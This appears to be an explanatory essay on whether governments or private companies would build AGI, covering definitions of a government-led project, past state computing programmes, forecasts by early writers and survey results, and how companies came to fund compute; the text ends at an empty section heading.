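# Who would build AGI: early expectations of government projects and the lead taken by private companies

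## What a government-led AI project is, and the state programmes early writers knew

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do. The most important kind of that work is AI research, because if AI systems take it over, each generation can help build a better successor, and capability may rise very fast. Such a rise is usually called an intelligence explosion. Even a tenfold speed-up of research would fit ten years of progress into one. A country or company that built AGI first might gain a large military and economic lead, so people who took AGI seriously have long asked who would build it.

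Before 2015, many early writers on AGI expected a state to build it, through a military programme or a national crash effort, while others expected companies, academics or small groups to do so. In practice, private companies took the lead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which works through a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, describes current development as mostly private, with minimal oversight. Some steps in the reasoning from "AGI is powerful" to "governments will build it" held up better than others. Judging them requires some idea of what would count as a government building AGI, and of what state programmes in computing and AI had achieved when those writers made their predictions.

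### Four questions behind "government-led"

A project may be called "government-led" because the government pays for the work, directs it, employs the people who do it, or owns the result. Governments often do only some of these, so people who agree on the facts about a project can still disagree about whether the government leads it. A professor on a defence grant spends state money, but she chooses her own problems, works for a university and publishes what she finds. The US Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, but a private partner operates it.

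Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, needed a definition that would give a yes or a no, because they wanted forecasters to put a number on it. They held a three-hour online workshop for six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The main question was how likely a project led by the US government was to build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold (the average answer was 34%, assuming that someone in the United States builds such a system by the end of 2035). A project counted as government-led if it met two conditions:

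- The government decides whether and when development of the model starts and stops.
- The government acquires the finished model, and so decides how to deploy it, or whether to deploy it at all.

A government can meet the control condition by having official authority to start and stop the training, even if a company carries out all the work. It need not choose the training data or any technical settings. It also need not hold the only copy of the model, but it must be free to use its own copy as it sees fit. The definition excludes much of what people would ordinarily call government involvement, such as strict regulation or the purchase of a system that someone else has already finished.

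A project would fail the acquisition requirement if the White House received a daily report on a company's training run and could halt it, but never did, and the company released the model on its own. It would fail the control requirement if a law obliged companies to hand over a copy of any model with militarily important abilities, but the government played no part in the training. Anderson-Samways and Delaney note that a combination of the two arrangements could pass. The government would then be leading the project even if it had paid nothing and hired nobody, because their test considers direction and ownership but not funding or employment.

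Very different organisations can therefore qualify. The workshop distinguished five: a consortium of two or more laboratories under government coordination, a single government laboratory, a company that the government takes over partway through the work (nationalisation), a company under a voluntary contract, and a company that the government compels by law. Nationalisation qualifies only if it happens before training ends, because a government that takes over later has not directed the system's development. Two participants thought a later takeover was more likely, since officials would probably react to impressive results and might not recognise a promising training run while it was under way.

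Because the test is yes-or-no, it counts nearly all degrees of government involvement in AI the same as no involvement.

### The Manhattan Project, the ARPANET and a sale to an army

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the usual model for a government AGI project. The US Army directed it, under General Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers. The government paid for the work and owned the plants, the materials and the bombs, but contractors employed most of the people. The University of California held the contract for the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the weapons. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

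The Manhattan Project clearly meets both parts of the test, since the government decided when to begin and took the finished weapons, but most of its staff were not civil servants. A "Manhattan Project for AGI" could likewise leave most researchers on company payrolls.

The ARPANET, the computer network that was the forerunner of the internet, is a less clear case. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) decided to build it, paid for it and opened it in 1969. An engineering firm, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, built the switching computers, while universities and research institutes connected their own machines and did much of the work on the protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. Anderson-Samways and Delaney group the ARPANET with the Manhattan Project as a government-led consortium. That seems right on their two conditions, because ARPA controlled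 the start and owned the network. But the researchers published the protocols openly, so the part with the most lasting value was available to everyone. The two conditions don't account for this openness, which would matter a great deal to a government that wanted AGI for an advantage over its rivals.

A company that trains a model with its own money and then sells it to an army is running a private project with a military customer, because the army had no control over development. The company chose when to start and stop, employed the staff and still owns the model. The army meets the acquisition condition if it receives a copy that it can run as it likes, but not if it receives only access on the company's terms.

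### Why a state project looked like the default

To twentieth-century writers on advanced AI, the state was an obvious candidate to build it, partly because it already funded much of the field. Some early money was private, including the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. But the US Air Force financed the RAND Corporation, where Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw worked with Herbert Simon on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems, and the Office of Naval Research funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network. In 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider created ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, which for years was the main funder of the AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, trace ARPA's later plans for AI back to Licklider's campaign to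 join people and computers more closely.

Government support for computing went beyond research grants. In *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Alic (2003) points out that defence spending helped create computer science as a research community and whole occupations of programmers and systems analysts, and that government agencies were major buyers of hardware and software from the beginning.

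The expected scale of an AGI project also suggested that a government would lead it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave their participants a list of 35 past American innovations, in five classes, and worked out which had come from government-led projects. The share was 78% among megaprojects, defined as those that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP, and someone who expected AGI to be hugely expensive would naturally compare it to these. The share was only 23% among historically significant AI developments, so someone who thought AI's own history was the better guide would guess the opposite. But that class includes later company models that earlier writers could not have known about. The examples they did have were a series of state programmes with ambitions close to AGI.

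### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. It aimed to build a new kind of computer that would reason over stored knowledge, whereas existing machines mostly did arithmetic. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The project ran for eleven years, and a follow-on project continued the work on a much smaller budget until March 1995.

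The programme made an explicit bet on logic programming. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, by ICOT, the institute at the centre of the programme, names logical inference as the core function of future computing and logic programming as the language for it. In a logic program the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the machine works out what follows from them. The search for an answer branches in many directions, so the engineers planned to spread it over many processors at once. They worked in three stages, from single-processor machines to parallel ones and then to applications, and planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one. This let them learn from results, but logic programming remained central throughout.

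Much of the engineering succeeded, though slowly. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported a machine with 64 processors rather than the 1,000 first announced. By the end of the project, ICOT had about 1,000 processors in operation in total. Its theorem prover sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, and later settled some open problems in abstract algebra.

The project's results were hard to put to practical use. Uchida (1994) reports in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that a ministry committee rated them highly as research but thought them too far from the market's needs for computer companies to sell within a few years. The major software ran only on the project's own machines, while manufacturers had started to sell general-purpose parallel computers that ran Unix, a widely used operating system. The follow-on project set about rewriting the software for these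 computers and giving it away. Its budget was ¥1.3 billion a year, compared with the ¥7.2 billion the main project had received in fiscal 1991.

The answers to the four questions are mixed for this project too. The state paid for it, but many of the researchers were on loan from Japanese companies and went back to them after a few years, and the software ended up in the public domain.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

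The Fifth Generation alarmed the US Congress, which helped DARPA win money for its own programme, Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993. Its goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, hear, speak and reason. The programme cost $1,000,417,775.68 on top of DARPA's ordinary computing research, according to records that Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, but withdrew its support before they had finished and never gave them complete access to its files, so their account is unofficial and incomplete.

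Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the plan as a pyramid. From bottom to top, its layers were infrastructure (such as chip-making services), microelectronics, new computer designs with many processors in parallel, AI software, and machine intelligence. Kahn expected progress in each layer to contribute to the one above. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, did not think Congress would pay for a general technology base, so he insisted on products: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and battle-management software for the Navy. The AI part of the plan relied heavily on expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and on the hope that researchers could build one general version to serve many purposes.

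The components of the general expert system worked, but nobody could combine them. Computer vision also fell short, and DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded the targets set in 1983, and the Navy received two useful planning systems. A logistics program called DART was said to have justified all the programme's spending on AI through its use in the 1991 Gulf War, though an agency's supporters are likely to make such claims. The management changed course at least eight times. By the early 1990s DARPA had moved its effort to fast numerical computing, and Congress never asked for an accounting.

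Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed because its parts never connected, but add that it probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme. They estimate that perhaps 85% of DARPA's projects fail, which the agency accepts as a consequence of doing ambitious research. Alic thinks it is misleading to call the programme a failure, because it had many different aims and complex technologies mature slowly. He also notes that 90% of the parallel computers from its best-known hardware company, Thinking Machines, went to federal agencies or defence contractors. The two views are compatible, since the programme did reasonably well at funding computer research but did not meet the state's goal of building an intelligent machine.

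### The European Union's Human Brain Project

The European Union took another route in October 2013, when it launched the Human Brain Project. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) gives the central aim as a computer simulation of the human brain, with tens of billions of neurons and tens of trillions of connections, and the planned cost as €1.19 billion over ten years. A working simulation would be one possible way to reach AGI, though the project's stated purposes were mainly in neuroscience, medicine and computing. Under its director, Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, the project set out to build up from detailed models of cells to the whole brain.

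Within a year, many neuroscientists were publicly protesting against the project. Their letter to the European Commission in July 2014 began with 154 signatures and, according to Scientific American, quickly passed 800. Science Business reported in *Brainstorm* (2014) that the critics wanted more basic research before anyone tried to model the brain in software. They also objected that the core project had dropped experimental cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains perceive, remember and decide. In a book chapter on the dispute, Haueis and Slaby describe how this omission and the emphasis on computing infrastructure raised doubts about whether the project was about the brain at all.

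A mediation committee of 27 scientists reported in March 2015 and sided with the critics on almost every point. It found the plan to simulate the whole brain "overly ambitious" (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project*, 2015). It also criticized the project for concentrating power in a few leading scientists and told the directors to break the simulation into smaller pieces, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). The project's board then took over the duties of Markram and the two other executive directors.

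The budget shrank as well. Total funding, including partners' contributions, came to €607 million, of which the EU supplied €406 million, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Final Human Brain Project Summit*. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an official review for the Commission, wrongly credit the whole sum to the EU. They praise the science, citing over 3,000 publications, a highly detailed digital atlas of the brain, a model of epilepsy that had reached a clinical trial, and EBRAINS, a shared computing platform for brain research. But they judge the project mainly against the goal of building such a platform. Nobody in the project simulated a whole human brain cell by cell, and Pipa and colleagues concede that large cell-level simulations remain out of reach for most researchers.

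### How a well-funded programme can still fail

Roland and Shiman compare Strategic Computing with the Apollo spacecraft to show that money speeds up work people already know how to do. The spacecraft had more than seven million parts that had to work together, but every part either existed or was within reach, so engineers could fix a lagging one by spending more on it. DARPA's managers had to connect parts that nobody had yet invented. The Army's vehicle needed software that could turn millions of data points into a coherent picture of the road, but researchers had no reliable method for doing this, and better chips could not make up for the lack of one.

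A project committed to one approach also becomes outdated as the rest of the industry advances. The Japanese engineers built special machines around a special language, and by the time they had finished, their software had to be moved off that hardware to remain useful. DARPA made a smaller mistake of this sort when it bought its researchers LISP machines, computers specialised for a favourite AI programming language, just as the field was moving to ordinary workstations. It recovered quickly because the rest of the programme did not depend on them.

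Early commitment is politically hard to avoid, because a legislature will rarely vote a billion dollars for open-ended exploration. Sponsors therefore promise a definite product, which commits them to an approach before the evidence is in. Researchers with other ideas are then left out of the budget, which is roughly what happened to the cognitive neuroscientists in Europe. Sometimes the better idea is left out too. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, remarks that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support in the same years that Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI.

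Planning was probably not solely to blame. Gwern plausibly suggests in *ARPA and SCI* that the obstacles of the 1980s may have been insurmountable. None of the three programmes relied mainly on large neural networks trained on data, the approach companies later used to make their progress, but nobody in the 1980s had the computing power to train such networks. A more flexible programme might have wasted less without coming any closer to AGI.

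The Manhattan Project started from a better position. Physicists had understood nuclear fission since 1939, so the project's leaders knew how a bomb would work in principle. No one had equivalent knowledge about AGI in 1983 or 2013. Groves also hedged by having the project enrich uranium by several methods, make plutonium as well, and work on more than one bomb design. In the summer of 1944, the scientists at Los Alamos concluded that the simplest design would not work with plutonium from reactors. They reorganised the laboratory around another design, called implosion, and tested it successfully in July 1945.

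## Who writers before 2015 expected to build AGI

Writers before 2015 disagreed about who would build AGI. Some expected rival states to build it, and others expected companies or a small team. Two of the papers that did most to spread the idea of an intelligence explosion named no builder. Some writers who expected a government to end up with AGI thought it might take over a company's project instead of starting its own.

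The earliest of these writers was I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing. He coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularised the event's other common name, the "singularity", in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned against intelligent machines in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), while the inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to them in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In 2008 the computer scientist Hugo de Garis forecast a world war over them in *The Artilect War*. That year the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly they would arrive on the blog Overcoming Bias.

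Three more texts followed: *Singularity Rising* (2012) by the economist James Miller, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) by the essayist Brian Tomasik, and *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

| Author | Year | Expected builder | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965/66 | Names none | Discusses how to design the machine and what it would be worth |
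| Vinge | 1993 | Names none | Competition drives everyone forward, whatever governments want |
| Joy | 2000 | Companies | Robotics has large commercial uses and needs no rare materials |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Many companies and laboratories at once | Each small advance pays for itself |
| de Garis | 2008 | A large industry, and rival national agencies | Demand for household robots; military rivalry between the US and China |
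| Yudkowsky | 2008 | A single project, possibly a small team | A few key ideas could give one project a runaway lead |
| Hanson | 2008 | Many organisations across the economy | Progress comes from many small innovations, which spread |
| Miller | 2012 | Rival states, in his military scenarios | An obedient superhuman AI would be worth more than nuclear weapons |
| Tomasik | 2013 | Quite possibly a government, perhaps by seizing a company's project | National security |
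| Bostrom | 2014 | Leaves it open, but expects states to step in near the end | Nobody knows how hard the problem is; the security stakes are extreme |

These ten well-known authors are not a representative sample of everyone who thought about AGI, so readers can't infer much about how common each view was by counting the rows. The authors' reasons are more useful because readers can check them against later events.

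### Good and Vinge

Good's paper begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", meaning a machine far better than any human at every intellectual task, including designing machines. He thought the first one would be extremely expensive, which might suggest a government as the buyer, but he did not draw that conclusion.

Good had come closer to naming a builder a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He predicted that engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For a little more money, they could build the equivalent of the baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Science would then advance explosively. Good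 guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

He then supposed that the first two such machines might appear in America and Russia. This did not worry him much, because he assumed that the machines would confer, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. He called this a possible route to world government, and wrote that sooner or later there should be only one machine, under the control of the United Nations.

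Writing during the Cold War, Good imagined one machine for each superpower but did not specify who would build them. In the Soviet Union, any large computer project was a state project. In America, the builder could have been the Air Force, a university or a company such as IBM. Good's notes cite both IBM's research journal and Rosenblatt's Navy-funded work on the perceptron.

Vinge presented his paper at a symposium that a NASA research centre helped to sponsor. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and he listed four ways it might come about. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. A single project could take the first route, but nobody in particular would build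 a network that woke up. Vinge also thought that extending human intelligence with computers was very likely easier than building a pure AI, and that it was already happening in ordinary research on networks and interfaces. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved.

Vinge argued that governments would fail if they tried to stop AGI. Even if every government in the world feared it, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. These advantages give states and companies the same motive to build AGI, so we can't infer from his argument which would build it first.

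### Joy's contrast between military and corporate technology

Joy argued that companies would build intelligent machines, and he thought this made the machines more dangerous. In his view, the most threatening technologies of the twentieth century were nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which were largely military and had been developed in government laboratories. He expected those of the twenty-first to be genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which had clear commercial uses and which companies were developing "almost exclusively". He counted intelligent machines as part of robotics and thought computers would be powerful enough for them by about 2030.

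Part of his explanation was that the new technologies promised enormous profits and companies were pursuing them under competitive pressure in a global market. He added that there was no profit in publicising the dangers.

Joy also argued that the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Building a nuclear weapon had required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes also tended to be large. With the new technologies, knowledge alone would enable even individuals or small groups to cause great harm. Joy was mainly thinking about misuse, but the point also matters for who builds AGI, because a government cannot easily monopolise a technology that needs no scarce input.

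As a young programmer at Berkeley, Joy worked for the government agency DARPA, putting the university's version of Unix on the internet, and then left to help found the computer company Sun. He also wrote at length about the Manhattan Project, though he did not use it as a model for who would build intelligent machines. He was struck that the physicists carried on after Germany surrendered, even though they had started because they feared a German bomb. He put this down to momentum, and he thought the developers of the new technologies would find it just as hard to stop.

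To show where this could lead, Joy quoted Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec imagined robot industries competing for matter and energy until ordinary people could no longer afford to live. Governments might delay this for a long time by taxing the industries, and could pass laws requiring them to be "nice". In this future, governments tax and regulate the builders but don't build anything themselves.

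Joy was right that companies would take the lead, and his point about profit has held up well. His point about facilities has not, at least for the most capable AI models, which companies train in very large data centres full of specialised chips.

Kurzweil also expected the private sector to do most of the work, but he was more optimistic about the result. *The Singularity Is Near* describes AI as emerging from many separate efforts, each improving a product or service enough to pay for the next step. No single organisation would build AGI, because intelligent machines would already be in use throughout the economy by the time they matched people. He thought this gradual spread would help keep the machines in line with human values.

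### Writers who expected a state

De Garis expected both companies and governments to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), his term for machines with vastly more than human intelligence. He predicted that household robots would become more capable every year until the industry making them was the largest in the world. He also expected countries to set up rival national institutions for building artificial brains, as they had set up NASA and the European Space Agency. He expected China to overtake the United States as the dominant power, and thought neither country's defence ministry could risk letting the other country get ahead in intelligent robot soldiers. He considered this military pressure even stronger than the economic pressure.

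In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis predicted that within 10 to 20 years the world would spend hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on brain-based computing, which is more than the entire world economy produces. His own project was small. *The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009) describes a four-year plan to evolve between 10,000 and 50,000 small neural networks on special hardware and connect them into an artificial brain that would control a robot. The budget was 10.5 million RMB, or about $1.5 million, less than half a percent of what Japan had spent on the Fifth Generation. According to the post *the china brain project and the future of industry* (2009), the project had a staff of 20 at Xiamen University. Conference notes in the same post mention the possibility that AI programmes would move to China to work with de Garis because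 the American economy was doing badly.

Miller treated AGI as a military prize. He thought a country that created an obedient superhuman AI would control everything and could immediately shut down its rivals' projects. In one of his scenarios, an American president has ordered the CIA to penetrate the Chinese programme but has little hope of success, because the programme has only twenty people, all software engineers. The American programme is also small. Miller therefore allowed that a government project could be much smaller than Los Alamos, which had thousands of staff.

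Tomasik thought militaries were unlikely to let private research continue indefinitely once it threatened national security. He expected the US military to confiscate a promising project at some point, unless the military was already ahead in secret. The companies he had in mind were Google and Goldman Sachs in 2013, and Google and Facebook in a 2016 revision. He said only that there was a "decent chance" that governments would be first. Bostrom likewise expected a state to try to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to success, but he left open whether the project would be a huge programme, a small group or even a lone programmer.

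These writers made two different predictions. In de Garis's and Miller's scenarios, states run their own projects. Tomasik and Bostrom also allowed for a company doing most of the work before a state steps in. The second prediction is much harder to disprove, because we would expect a long period of private leadership if it were true. A project that a state took over in this way would also not always count as government-led under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition, which excludes takeovers after training.

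A third, weaker claim, easily confused with the other two, is that governments would not stop AGI from being built. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers describes discussing the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They considered whether the American government might try to prevent AGI because of its risks, and agreed that it would not, since this would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Their reasoning resembles Vinge's. It gives a government a reason to allow AGI, which it can do by leaving its companies alone. Carl Shulman, who wrote about AGI and arms control in 2009, and others who analysed an arms race also had to assume that states would compete directly.

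Bostrom had earlier given a reason to doubt that a crash programme would work quickly. The US government owned some of the fastest computers in the late 1990s, and his paper from that time, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, mentions a $94 million machine that the government had ordered for testing and developing nuclear weapons. It would perform three trillion operations per second, twice as many as the best computer then available. Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding would add little computing power in the short term. At the same price per operation, a machine a hundred times faster would have cost more than $9 billion. Chips were improving, so a project that waited would get the same power for far less money, which made waiting look better than a crash programme for both governments and companies.

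### The case for a small team

Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, a small charity that at first hoped to build AGI itself. In his debate with Hanson, he argued that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He pointed out that a human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a similar overall structure, but only humans have built cities and rockets. So a few ideas might separate a weak AI from a very powerful one. An AI that could rewrite its own program could also use each improvement to find the next, without buying anything from outside. If ideas are the scarce resource, a small team might have them first, and a government could not get them simply by spending more.

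He compared this process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a stadium at the University of Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out below a certain threshold and grows by itself just above it, so the comparison shows how a small difference could have a large effect. It gives little support to the idea of an independent team, however, because Fermi's group worked for the Manhattan Project.

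Hanson replied that nothing in economic history looked like this. Farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously, but no single village or factory took over the world, because neighbours copied what worked. He expected AI to improve through many small innovations, which organisations would trade and imitate. He also thought engineers might copy human brains in software before anyone understood intelligence well enough to design it, and that copying them would take large, costly efforts.

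So far, the leading organisations have been much larger than the team Yudkowsky had in mind. There are also fewer of them than Hanson's picture of an economy-wide process would suggest.

### The Oxford poll of January 2011

Early polls on AGI mostly asked when it would arrive. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) mentions a poll of academic AI researchers at a 2006 conference and a 2007 online survey that drew 888 responses to a single question about the date. It reports no results from either on who would build AGI.

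Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked about both in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. They gave a paper questionnaire to participants at a machine intelligence conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2011, and received 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This definition is close to the meaning of AGI used here.

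Participants estimated the probability that each of six types of organisation would develop such a system first: industry, academia, military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, and "other". Industry, academia and the military received the highest estimates, with no statistically significant difference between the three. Small groups and open-source projects generally received lower estimates. Suggestions under "other" included the finance industry and an accident in a project that was only trying to build a specialised AI.

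With 35 answers, only a fairly large gap would have been statistically significant. If individual answers typically varied by 20 percentage points, for example, two averages would have to differ by about 10 points for an ordinary test to detect the difference. So the participants may have leaned towards one of the three without the poll showing it.

It does suggest that this group did not regard government leadership as the obvious outcome. If three options are roughly level, none can have much more than a third of the total. That is close to the 34% that the workshop participants gave for a US government-led project in 2025, although they were answering a narrower question about a different kind of system.

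The categories also overlap. One participant noted that military AI draws on industry and academia. Sandberg and Bostrom added that a state would presumably turn a breakthrough in either into a project of its own if it looked strategically important. A participant who expected this could reasonably have put the probability under "industry", where the work began, or under "military/government", where it would end up. A university laboratory with a DARPA grant is similarly hard to classify.

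Views on this question did not differ significantly between philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and other respondents. Respondents who gave more weight to an open-source project also tended to give more weight to an extremely good outcome. This was one of only three correlations in the survey that stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt". The participants had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, and some had come in groups that probably shared views. In a blog post about the poll, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3, 2011), Sandberg wrote that it "doesn't prove anything in particular". He also remarked that people who answer such surveys seem to think about the subject in much the same way. That would make agreement among several small polls less convincing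 than it looks.

### The AGI-09 survey

Goertzel and colleagues conducted the other survey at AGI-09, an AGI research conference held near Washington in March 2009. Of the 21 participants they questioned, eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Six worked at independent AI research groups or information technology organisations, and two at major corporations. The remaining two were a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney. Goertzel and colleagues list nobody as working for a military or an intelligence agency.

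Participants in one survey estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AI to pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation well enough to seem human, came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company focused on profit. They gave a separate estimate for each source. They were not asked which of the three was most likely to come first, so we can't use their answers as a forecast of who would build AGI. Someone could think a military AGI the most dangerous of the three and also the least likely.

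The answers varied widely. Four participants put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever built the system. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders. The others thought the builder mattered, but they disagreed about which builder was worst. Some worried mostly about the AI itself, and others about what the people in control of it might do.

A question about funding bears more directly on government projects. Participants estimated when AI would reach several milestones under normal funding, and then again if the field received $100 billion a year, about a hundred times what DARPA had spent on Strategic Computing in ten years. The estimates moved by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' later summary, *AGI-09 Survey*. The result is less reliable because some participants' forms misprinted the amount as $1 billion.

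Most of them doubted that so much money would help greatly, and a few thought it would slow the field down. One said scholars would spend their time on fundraising and administration, and another feared corruption and the suppression of dissenting views. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from "a few dedicated, capable researchers", who did not need huge budgets. Yudkowsky's small team was based on the same expectation. Others said researchers would have to build each generation of tools on the last, which takes time even in a crash programme.

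Several participants recommended modest grants to many groups with different approaches rather than a "Manhattan Project" committed to one. Some cited the Fifth Generation as a well-funded effort that had failed because it followed a single paradigm. The published paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports the same scepticism, which was strongest about funding concentrated in a few approaches.

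Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were very likely sincere, since the participants stood to gain from more funding. This is fair, but the participants' interests differed. A researcher with an unusual approach might well expect a $100 billion programme to choose someone else's. AI Impacts also notes that people who attend an AGI conference are probably much more optimistic than most about how soon AGI will arrive, and such optimists may see less need for a large programme.

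The community was also small. Ben Goertzel, who helped run the survey, co-wrote de Garis's report on the China-Brain Project. Neither this survey nor the Oxford poll set out to question the officials who would have had to start a government project or the executives who later financed the private ones. The participants' comments on funding were about theories, tools and talented people, but companies later made much of their progress by spending very large sums on computing power.

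## How companies came to outspend governments on computing

One reason to expect a government to build AGI was its expected cost. Supporters of public funding for very large research projects have long argued that only a government can bear their cost and risk.

Sam Altman took a milder view along these lines in *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), published the year he helped found OpenAI. He wanted governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, and suggested that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Companies would not have to disclose their methods, he wrote, although governments that got serious about the technology were "likely to out-resource any private company". He thanked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for reading drafts of the post.

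Altman still thought that US companies had a huge head start and would probably be involved in some way. He was predicting what governments would spend once they got serious, and no government has yet tried to outspend the companies on AGI, so nobody knows whether he was right. But the companies' spending shows that the stronger claim, that only a state could pay, was wrong.

### How one model pays for the next

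Companies could pay for the computing because they did not have to find all the money at once. A company that develops AI models first pays for compute, the processing power used to train and run them, out of an existing business, such as Google's advertising, or with money from investors. It trains a model and sells access to it, or uses it to improve a product that already makes money. If the model does well, the company has more revenue, and investors will usually value the company more highly, so it can also raise more by borrowing or selling shares. It spends the money on more compute, trains a larger model, and repeats the process.

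*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) traces the start of this loop to the early 2020s, when companies were beginning to train models with commercial uses, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and the models behind GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. These models attracted investment, which paid for better machines. Companies used the machines to train more capable models, which brought in more users. Kurzweil had expected something similar when he wrote that each small advance in AI would pay for the next.

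The loop could start with private money because the early machines were fairly cheap. Pilz and colleagues estimate the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer at various dates, in 2025 dollars:

| Date | Leading AI supercomputer | Owner | Hardware cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US Department of Energy | $200 million | 13 MW |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US Department of Energy | $600 million | 40 MW |
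| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | $900 million | 40 MW |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | $7 billion | 300 MW |

The cost of the leading machines grew about 1.9-fold each year. A company trying to raise $7 billion in 2019, without a product, might well have failed. But by 2025 investors had seen several generations of models earn money. Companies may have taken the lead earlier than the table shows, because Google publishes little about the machines it builds from its own chips.

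Many of the developers don't own the computers they use. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. The cloud companies can use this rent to build more data centres. Building is also less risky for them because, if one developer's model fails, they can rent the same chips to somebody else. Google and Meta can also use their chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and both companies say that AI has recently helped their advertising businesses grow.

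A crash programme has no comparable income. A half-finished atomic bomb was useless, and only the government would buy a finished one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) describes how much the bomb project depended on political backing. The project was first estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. In February 1944, congressional leaders in effect agreed to fund it without limit, although they knew almost nothing about it.

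Fear of a German bomb sustained the Manhattan Project, and fear of Soviet dominance in space sustained Apollo. Funding for both rose and then fell quickly. The Congressional Research Service compares them with federal energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s, which had to produce something private customers would buy. In that period the government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that industry thought too uncertain. The corporation closed in 1986, partly because energy had become cheaper and the Reagan administration did not support it.

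AI is more like energy than the atomic bomb because most of its customers are private. Unlike with energy, companies were willing to take the risk themselves, since even a model far short of AGI was worth paying for.

### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the companies' plans for 2026

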